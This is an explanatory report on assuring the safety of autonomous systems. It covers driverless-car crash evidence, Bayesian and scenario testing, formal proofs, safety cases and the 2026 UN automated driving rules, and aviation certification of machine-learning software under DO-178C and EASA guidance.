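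There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the human drivers around them in these cities and on these streets, but it does not show whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure even if nobody had died. Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities has much snow, and the comparison does not cover other companies' cars.

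Regulators could not have had this evidence when they first had to decide whether to allow driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads as of 2020. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Any confidence that the cars' death rate would match that of human drivers had to come largely from other evidence.

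### What can stand in for miles

Zhao and colleagues offer a careful way of including what assessors know before a road test. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the design meets an engineering goal. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. If the test produces no failures, the pessimistic case is that the car either only just meets the goal or is slightly worse than the acceptable limit. For prior confidence θ, goal ε and limit p, the failure-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence that the car is within the limit are then approximately:

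n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Suppose the limit is the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, and the goal is one hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident that the system meets the goal needs about 273 million miles of driving, almost the same as the classical calculation requires. At 90 per cent prior confidence, the figure falls to 69 million. At 95 per cent, no miles are needed, because the assessor already believes a stronger claim than the one being tested.

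The main task is therefore to justify the prior confidence. One possible basis is the record of earlier systems from the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no view and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successful projects. But confirming that even one of them had met the goal in this example would take about 27 billion failure-free miles, so building such a record is impractical. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing confidence from simulation and from verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that only has to stop the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also finds that the method makes road testing feasible when confidence is already relatively high.

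The formula also assumes that each mile is an independent test. If a car drives the same quiet streets every day, the thousandth trip may reveal little new. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent.

Scenario-based testing reduces the miles of driving needed by staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. Engineers want to show that such encounters cause no more than one death in 100 million miles, which allows one death per 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three over t, about 3,000 staged encounters without a fatal impact on the dummy would be enough. A car would have to drive about 300 million miles to meet that many by chance.

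For this to work, the staged encounters must resemble real ones in speed, visibility and how people move, and the estimate of how often such encounters occur must be right. The list of scenarios must also include everything that contributes much to the risk, even something as easy to overlook as the lit advertisement in Tallinn.

Simulation lets engineers run many more variations at low cost, and Waymo had already simulated more than ten billion miles by 2020. This adds the assumption that the simulator reproduces whatever would cause a failure. If it renders every glass wall as visible to the sensors, another billion simulated miles will not reveal that a robot drives into glass. Engineers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of physical tests, then comparing details such as when the software detected a dummy and where the vehicle stopped. Agreement on a dry track in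 daylight supports simulations of similar conditions, but is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for rain at night.

Waymo also used simulation to replay fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo's road mileage cannot yet provide. But the crashes all came from human driving, so they could not include any kind that only a driverless car would cause.

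### Why an update weakens old evidence

Each of these calculations applies to a particular system in particular conditions. Strigini, in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. But developers of driverless cars change the software often, partly to fix problems that testing reveals.

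A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Suppose an old version had a convincing safety record, and engineers think there is a 1 in 50 chance that an update has added a fault that kills someone every million miles. The update then adds an expected two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. The old version's record cannot rule out the new fault, because the old version did not contain it.

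Testing the new version can quickly reduce some of the danger. Three million failure-free miles would cut the chance that it contains such a fault from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 1,000. However, a fault that kills once in 50 million miles would go undetected in the same test 94 per cent of the time, and that fault alone would push the death rate above that of human drivers.

Repairs also become less valuable as software matures, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault gains almost nothing, so even a small chance of a bad repair can outweigh the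 benefit.

Old evidence still has some value after a small change to the system. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a new version or a new environment, provided that the assessor can state and justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. Such a belief is easier to justify after a correction to one map than after a complete retraining of the software that detects pedestrians.

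Waymo's published comparison pools all its software releases, so it is suited to measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but a claim about the newest release needs separate evidence. To show that one release matched the human rate of serious crashes, which Waymo puts at 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles on that release without a serious crash. The fleet had driven just over 220 million miles in total by June, when Waymo (2026) published results to the end of March, and about 50 million of those miles came after March. At that pace, 14 million miles would take about four weeks if every car ran the same release. Showing that a release matched the human rate of deaths would take well over a year. Passengers and other road users would be exposed to the release while this evidence was gathered.

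### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof covers every input that a model of the program allows, rather than a sample. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program must do, then show by logical deduction that the model satisfies it. They can prove, for example, that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it, even on inputs no tester would try. A separate program can check each step of the proof.

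Formal verification long took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, which is what a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but a machine can check them, so no person needs to read them all.

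The guarantees are exact but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check. A library could meet the specification and still return a wrong answer, because the specification does not define the right answer.

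In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs. They expected better techniques to reduce the first, which is that people and software tools can make mistakes in a proof. The second, more fundamental weakness is that a proof concerns a description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem at the time. Machine checking has since done much to reduce the first weakness, and Claude's work suggests that the cost of proofs will matter much less, but the second weakness remains. On the 737 MAX, for instance, a proof that MCAS responded to its sensor as specified would have given no protection, because the sensor reading was false.

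### Specifying a pedestrian

Specifications are hardest to write for perception, the part of an autonomous system that identifies objects from camera images and other sensor data. A braking specification can refer to speed, distance and time, but a specification for pedestrian detection would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that contains a pedestrian. It would have to include images of a child half hidden by a van, someone in a wheelchair and a person in a carnival costume, but exclude those showing only a reflection in a shop window or a life-size figure on a poster.

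Nobody knows how to write that definition in full, which is much of the reason engineers use machine learning for the task. They give the software labelled examples, and it finds a pattern. Proving that it labels all those examples correctly would show no more than testing it on them, and would not show how it handles a new street. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that the ability to prove such software correct was lacking despite intense research. Making proofs easier does not remove the obstacle, because the prover still needs a statement to prove.

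Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a set size to a given image will alter the software's answer. If the software detects a pedestrian in the image, it will also detect her when each pixel is slightly brighter or darker. But an image of the same pedestrian from another angle can differ from the first by more than the set size, so the guarantee does not cover it.

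Engineers can also prove that the rest of the car behaves safely as long as perception is correct. For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres per second, begin to brake half a second after detecting a pedestrian, and slow by 5 metres per second every second. It would cover 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so engineers can prove that it will stop before reaching a stationary pedestrian detected more than 15 metres away, if the brakes perform as specified. The proof lets testers concentrate on how often the car detects a pedestrian too late. They still have to estimate that rate from images, staged encounters and road miles, and a safety case must then justify combining the estimate with the proof.

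## What does a safety case add to tests and standards?

A safety case adds a written, step-by-step argument for why the evidence supports a claim about the system. Engineers would collect most of the evidence anyway, but writing out the argument shows where they have drawn a broader conclusion from a test result and what they assumed in doing so.

### A safety case for one hazard

The car in the braking example travels at 10 metres per second and can stop within 15 metres of detecting a pedestrian. Its manufacturer might claim that, on mapped streets in one city, the car will hit a pedestrian standing in its path no more than once in 10 million miles. This claim could rest on three smaller claims, illustrated here with invented figures.

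| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets a pedestrian standing in its path at most once in 1,000 miles | Logs from test driving | Routes in service resemble the test routes |
| It detects at most 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians too late, at 15 metres or less | 30,000 recorded encounters without a late detection | The recordings resemble encounters in service |
| It stops in time whenever it detects the pedestrian earlier | A formal proof and brake tests | The road gives enough grip |

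Multiplying the first two rates gives one late detection in 10 million miles, and the third claim rules out collisions after an early detection. The figure of 30,000 recordings comes from the rule of three, 3/t. If the engineers are 95 per cent confident in each of the two rates, they can count on only 90 per cent confidence in both together. A person stepping out from behind a van 8 metres ahead is a different hazard, which requires a separate argument.

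A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that only 300 of the recordings, or 1 per cent, come from unlit streets, although 10 per cent of encounters in service will happen there. If the car detects 1 in 500 pedestrians too late on those streets, there is a 55 per cent chance that the 300 recordings contain no late detection. In service, the unlit streets alone would produce a collision about every 5 million miles, twice the permitted rate. The main claim would then be false even though every test result was correct. The engineers could answer the defeater by recording a new sample with the right share of unlit streets, or by removing those streets from the operational design domain.

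Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, with arrows leading down to the claims that support it. A parallelogram holds the strategy for dividing a goal, which here is to separate detecting from stopping. Circles hold evidence, ovals hold assumptions, and a diamond under a goal marks an unfinished argument. The 2021 version of the notation's community standard also lets a reviewer attach a challenge, such as the one about unlit streets. A diagram makes a missing branch easier to spot, but a bad argument can still produce a tidy diagram.

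### Checklists and goals

A checklist standard lists the tests a product must pass. For example, it might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian at a stated speed and distance. Any laboratory can repeat the test and get a clear answer, and every manufacturer has to meet the same standard. But a checklist doesn't cover hazards that its authors left out.

A goal-based standard states the required result and leaves the manufacturer to show how the system achieves it. Some rules combine such goals with requirements that have a pass or fail result. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes these pass or fail requirements from general ones, which come with no metric, using examples from an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. For the general requirements, a manufacturer has to supply a convincing argument as well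 as data. An assessor then has to judge the argument, which takes more skill than reading a test result, and two assessors may disagree.

UL 4600, a goal-based standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the product's whole life, including maintenance and updates, and an independent assessment of that case. Like a checklist, it gives long lists of things that engineers might have forgotten, and they must either deal with many of these or explain why they do not apply. It sets no acceptable crash rate and prescribes no technology. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal after launch that a claim in the safety case is false. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that older car standards, which deal with hardware and software failures and with functions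 that perform inadequately, are not enough for systems that take over the driving.

Two methods from the University of York set out how to build a safety case's argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, covers a machine-learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. At the data stage, engineers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If only 1 per cent of their recordings came from unlit streets, for example, they would have to explain why.

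SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), from 2022, covers the whole vehicle and its surroundings. Its eight stages include identifying hazardous scenarios, defining how the system should operate safely and managing hazardous failures. One stage deals with what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions, for instance when a street light fails and leaves a street unlit. A team could use SACE to decide how early the car must detect pedestrians, and AMLAS to argue that the detection software detects them that early.

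### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on the same rules because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

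Both texts are largely goal-based. According to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Both require the system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver" and present no unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group that supported the rules, objected in its comments on the draft that nobody has defined how to measure such a driver. It also said that the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" is unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other road users behave unpredictably.

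Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers need a safety management system covering development, production and operation, with periodic internal and external audits. The audits examine how the company works rather than how the car drives. They could check, for example, that someone is responsible for reviewing pedestrian near misses and has the authority to stop a release. The Alliance complained that the draft didn't specify how often to hold audits or set clear qualifications for auditors.

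The evidence about the vehicle comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, writes that no single method is sufficient. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible, and the draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on them. Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, but the draft did not require them to.

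The safety case brings this evidence together. It describes the system and its operational design domain, explains the safety concept, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. The draft also required an independent review of the case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wanted to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly to protect trade secrets.

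Vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving that protects the data from tampering and makes them available in standard formats through an electronic interface. The manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment drafted in May that specified camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the images from before the event would cover the last 70 metres of the approach, enough to show whether a pedestrian was visible before the car detected her.

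According to Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles after launch. It must notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. In the draft, the thresholds included injuries needing medical attention and damage that required a tow. The Alliance replied that buying a bandage at a pharmacy might meet the injury threshold, and that a trivial bump could break a sensor and leave a car undrivable. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, reports also cover performance limitations that affect driving within the declared domain and present an unreasonable risk, even if there has been no crash.

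The drafting group lists remote assistance, in which a distant human advises a driverless vehicle, among the topics the rules do not yet address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2026, also according to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 had no matching provision for assessing them. An authority could therefore apply a requirement without clear rules for judging whether it had been met. The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027.

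### Where the rules are binding

Regulation No. 185 does not yet bind anyone. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. Otherwise it enters into force for every member that has neither objected nor chosen to apply it later. A manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one of these countries could then sell it in the others without further checks on the matters the regulation covers. National law can still control the vehicle's use. In Britain, for instance, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds domestic authorisation and licensing.

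Under the global technical regulation, by contrast, members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of it, and must give written notice if they decide they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China has moved fastest. Its representative said in January that the corresponding national rules were based on the draft, with more detailed additions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published a mandatory standard on 30 July, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

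Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN text into regulation. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The Alliance argues that reviewing safety cases before launch would amount to government approval, which NHTSA has no legal authority to give. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is instead updating voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027. An American manufacturer can therefore be the only one who decides whether its safety case is good enough.

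### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

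The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and so treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's project team then rated the fire hazard from the duct as tolerable.

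The authors had already listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. They also needed to ask what would have to be true for fuel never to reach the duct, and whether anyone had checked those conditions. Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. He wanted to keep the method but call the documents "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people who knew the aircraft write them.

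Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, takes the criticism further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and engineers writing a safety case have to argue that their system is safe. Leveson recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. A manufacturer with a launch date has an even stronger reason to conclude that its system is safe than the Nimrod team had. But test results are open to the same bias, since somebody chooses which tests to run. A safety case at least contains an explicit argument that critics can challenge.

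### Independent review and defeaters

Independent review is the usual remedy. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, wants third parties to review automated vehicles' safety cases and wants manufacturers to publish summaries. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". But a reviewer's formal independence can achieve little. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that it had supported BAE Systems' work without having read the reports.

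Reviewers who do read the argument can find real faults. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in three industrial safety arguments that the organisations responsible had presented as finished work. This supports outside review, but earlier reviews had let the faults through. Reviewers need enough time, knowledge and access to check the evidence, and the freedom to reject the case without losing their next contract. The Alliance says that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft UN rules envisaged. The Alliance is an interested party, but if its claim is even roughly true, the first approvals will depend heavily on the manufacturers' own judgement.

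Another remedy is to make the search for defeaters part of writing the case. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein describe engineers as gaining confidence by removing reasons for doubt. For the driverless car, a doubter could attack the claim by producing a late detection, the evidence by showing that someone had mislabelled the recordings, or the inference by pointing out the shortage of unlit streets. That shortage doesn't make any test fail, so a team that looks only for failed tests would miss it.

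Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out in a 2020 manifesto, builds defeaters into a stricter form of safety case. Each step must be deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the claims beneath it are. Whoever writes the case must add a "side-claim" wherever a step depends on something unstated. In the pedestrian example, one side-claim is that the car never dismisses a person as a reflection after detecting her in time, a possibility the original table didn't address.

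Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure they use compares the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true with its probability if C is false:

K = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

The result runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores zero. Suppose a set of recordings has a 95 per cent chance of showing no late detections if the detection claim is true. If the car actually detects 1 in 500 pedestrians too late on unlit streets, 300 recordings from those streets have a 55 per cent chance of showing no late detections, which gives a score of 0.27. With 3,000 such recordings, the 55 per cent falls to 0.2 per cent and the score rises above 0.99. Engineers can use the measure to choose tests before running them, although they have to estimate the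 probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the people writing a safety case should stop looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument, when they have dealt with every credible one and can justify accepting any doubts that remain. A team that wants to launch may find few defeaters credible, so the procedure works better if someone else is responsible for finding them. Language models can help with the search. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues asked one to find defeaters in the assurance cases for a particle accelerator's protection system and for small drones. It found defeaters that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones, and current models are far more capable. But the experiment didn't test whether engineers who received these objections built safer systems.

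### Evidence on accidents

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Much of the support they found came from experience and expert opinion rather than controlled comparisons.

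The best-known natural experiment with safety cases comes from the British offshore oil industry. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every installation have a safety case, and the law required one from the early 1990s. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell over the following decades. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines, so safety cases may explain only part of the decline.

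Major accidents are too rare for a count of them to settle whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages two major accidents a decade and safety cases halve that rate. There would still be about a 26 per cent chance of two or more accidents in the next decade. If safety cases made no difference, there would be about a 41 per cent chance of one or none.

The UN reporting rules could allow a more informative comparison. For each serious occurrence, a regulator could check whether the manufacturer's safety case had included the hazard, and which claim or assumption turned out to be false. If most occurrences came from hazards missing from the safety case, better hazard analysis would help more than stricter argument. If they came from assumptions that were listed but never checked, as with the Nimrod, regulators would do better to focus on review.

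## Why do aviation's software rules not fit machine learning?

DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, builds confidence by linking the aircraft's requirements to every line of code that people write. Machine learning breaks those links because training determines most of a neural network's behavior.

### From requirements to code

Under DO-178C, engineers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them until they are detailed enough to program from. They record which code implements each requirement. Reviewers check these links in both directions for requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for. Testers then write tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would tend to repeat the programmer's mistakes.

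The last check is structural coverage, in which a tool records which parts of the code ran during those tests. As an invented example, suppose the software must warn pilots when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer writes:

```
warning = off
if height < 500 and wheels_up:
    warning = on
if flaps > 40:
    warning = off
```

The tester tries 300 feet with the wheels up, 300 feet with the wheels down, and 800 feet with the wheels up. The flaps, panels on the wing that pilots extend for landing, are at 20 degrees each time. The program passes all three tests, but the tool shows that the program's last line never ran. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), a gap like this indicates that a requirement is missing or that the code does something nobody specified. Here the programmer may have silenced the warning while working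 on something else and forgotten to remove the line. Pilots landing with the flaps at 45 degrees would then get no warning if they had left the wheels up.

The required coverage depends on the design assurance level, which is graded from A to E by how bad a failure could be. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For two conditions joined by "and", three of the four combinations are enough: both true, and each one false in turn (*Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search*, 2024). The three tests above follow that pattern, so they would catch an "or" typed by mistake in place of "and". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would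 miss it.

Coverage is informative because ordinary code treats large groups of inputs alike. The program does the same thing at 299 feet as at 300, so one test can stand in for many. But coverage can't show that the requirements are right, as MCAS on the 737 MAX illustrates.

### The same warning as a neural network

Suppose that engineers instead train a very small network on records of past flights. It calculates a score from three inputs and gives a warning if the score is above zero:

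score = 10 × wheels_up − height/100 − flaps/10 − 3

Here wheels_up is 1 if the wheels are up and 0 if they are down. The network scores 2, −8 and −3 on the three tests, so it passes them all. But with the wheels up at 300 feet and the flaps at 45 degrees, the score is −0.5 and the pilots get no warning. Training could produce this fault if pilots in the records had nearly always lowered the wheels before extending the flaps that far. A large flap angle would then have been a reliable sign that no warning was needed.

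In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. They work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2023) add that such coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or insufficient data.

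Traceability also fails. A network learns numbers called weights. An engineer who reads the formula above can see that the flaps should not have a weight. But a larger network may have millions of weights, and no engineer chose any of them to meet a particular requirement. An FAA research plan describes low-level traceability as unsuitable or infeasible for many AI technologies.

Often nobody can write complete requirements, as with pedestrian detection. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, call this arguably the most important reason for using machine learning.

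Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version of the level A criterion in which tests must show that each neuron in one layer independently affects each neuron in the next. This takes more than one test. But when the tests miss a pair of neurons, the tester has no requirement to compare the pair with, so it is hard to tell whether anything is wrong.

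Randomness is a less serious problem than people sometimes suppose, because a network is deterministic once engineers have frozen its weights. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, quoted by Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*, describes such a network as "Same input, same output every time." EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a web page about the European standards body's AI committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is wrong for these networks. The faulty warning network would fail in the same way on every landing with those inputs. Engineers can repeat any test, but they cannot infer from it how the network will respond to inputs they haven't tried.

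### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to supplement the old method with "learning assurance". Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, defines this as planned and systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, works on new data and is robust.

Engineers usually draw conventional software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws machine learning development as a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, engineers prepare data, train a model and verify it on ordinary computers. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. DO-178C still applies to the software in this second V.

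Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) followed this process in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. Helicopters have no sensor to measure their weight, so onboard systems rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and predictions of when parts will wear out. The network uses 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second for 12 seconds. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, assumed that the network would need level C.

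**Data management.** Engineers define the operational design domain and collect data that represent it. They check the data for errors and gaps, and keep the test data separate from the training data. EASA also wants records that link each version of a model to its data and training run, so that investigators can look there for the cause of a fault. For the weight estimator, the domain is a range for each of the 14 measurements. The team can narrow a range where data are scarce or the model performs badly, and the software marks an estimate as invalid if any measurement is out of range.

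The team couldn't specify the correct output for every input, so it set a statistical requirement that the network's average error be below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. On test data not used in training, the error was 1.9 per cent.

**Generalisation bounds.** EASA wants engineers to quantify how much worse a model might perform on new data. Valot and colleagues required 99 per cent confidence that the average error across the whole domain was within 5 per cent of the test result. For an average error m whose size varies with standard deviation s, a standard approximation gives the number of test samples needed as:

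n > (2.576s / 0.05m)²

The team needed 1,811 samples and had 2,110. Halving the tolerance would have required four times as many, about 7,200. The calculation accounts for chance variation in sampling, but it assumes that the samples come from the same mix of conditions as future flights.

A model has **robustness** if small disturbances to its inputs do not cause large changes in its output and it copes with adverse conditions. The weight estimator's robustness requirements covered only its arithmetic, so an estimator could meet them and still give the wrong weight. The team measured the effect of the smallest possible change in the inputs, and used a formal method to prove that no permitted input could push an intermediate result beyond the range the computer can store.

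**Deployment.** Engineers must show that the model on the aircraft matches the one they tested. Valot and colleagues built nine versions for different processors, compilers and number formats, and compared their outputs bit for bit with the trained model's. One version's outputs differed because its processor multiplied and added in a single step, rounding only once. On a machine that keeps three digits, for example, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the machine rounds the product first and 0.0001 if it doesn't. That version matched exactly after the team used a stricter compiler setting.

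A deployed model can also meet its requirements without exactly matching the trained model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two models' outputs never differ by more than a set amount, the deployed model's average error on the same data can exceed the trained model's by at most that amount. The deployed weight estimator's outputs could therefore differ from the trained one's by up to 1.1 per cent of maximum take-off weight and still meet the 3 per cent limit.

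### The levels EASA accepts

Issue 2 does not yet allow machine learning to perform functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, which require assurance level A or B. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. Designers sometimes develop a part to a lower level if an independent part can cover for its failure, but Issue 2 forbids such reductions inside a machine-learning component. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience and because methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels do not yet exist.

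EASA also grades AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. Even a Level 1 system can be too critical for machine learning if pilots rely on its advice when a mistake could destroy the aircraft.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, as the first step towards turning its guidance into formal specifications. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the first proposal keeps an initial limit on how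 critical an AI system can be and does not allow a system to keep learning in operation.

EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge). EASA did not mention any relaxation of the assurance-level limits in its announcement of the draft or in the overview it gave to Asian and Pacific regulators in September (EASA, 2026).

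*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes one possible exception. If an AI system is shown to make operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Depending on the final wording, machine learning might then qualify for some functions that now need level B. The safety benefit would need strong evidence because the evidence for the system itself would be weaker.

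### The FAA's case-by-case route

EASA wrote general guidance before approving its first applications, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety keeps existing certification methods where they work and starts with functions whose failure would have minor consequences. Where they don't work, the FAA and the applicant agree on other evidence and record it in an "issue paper".

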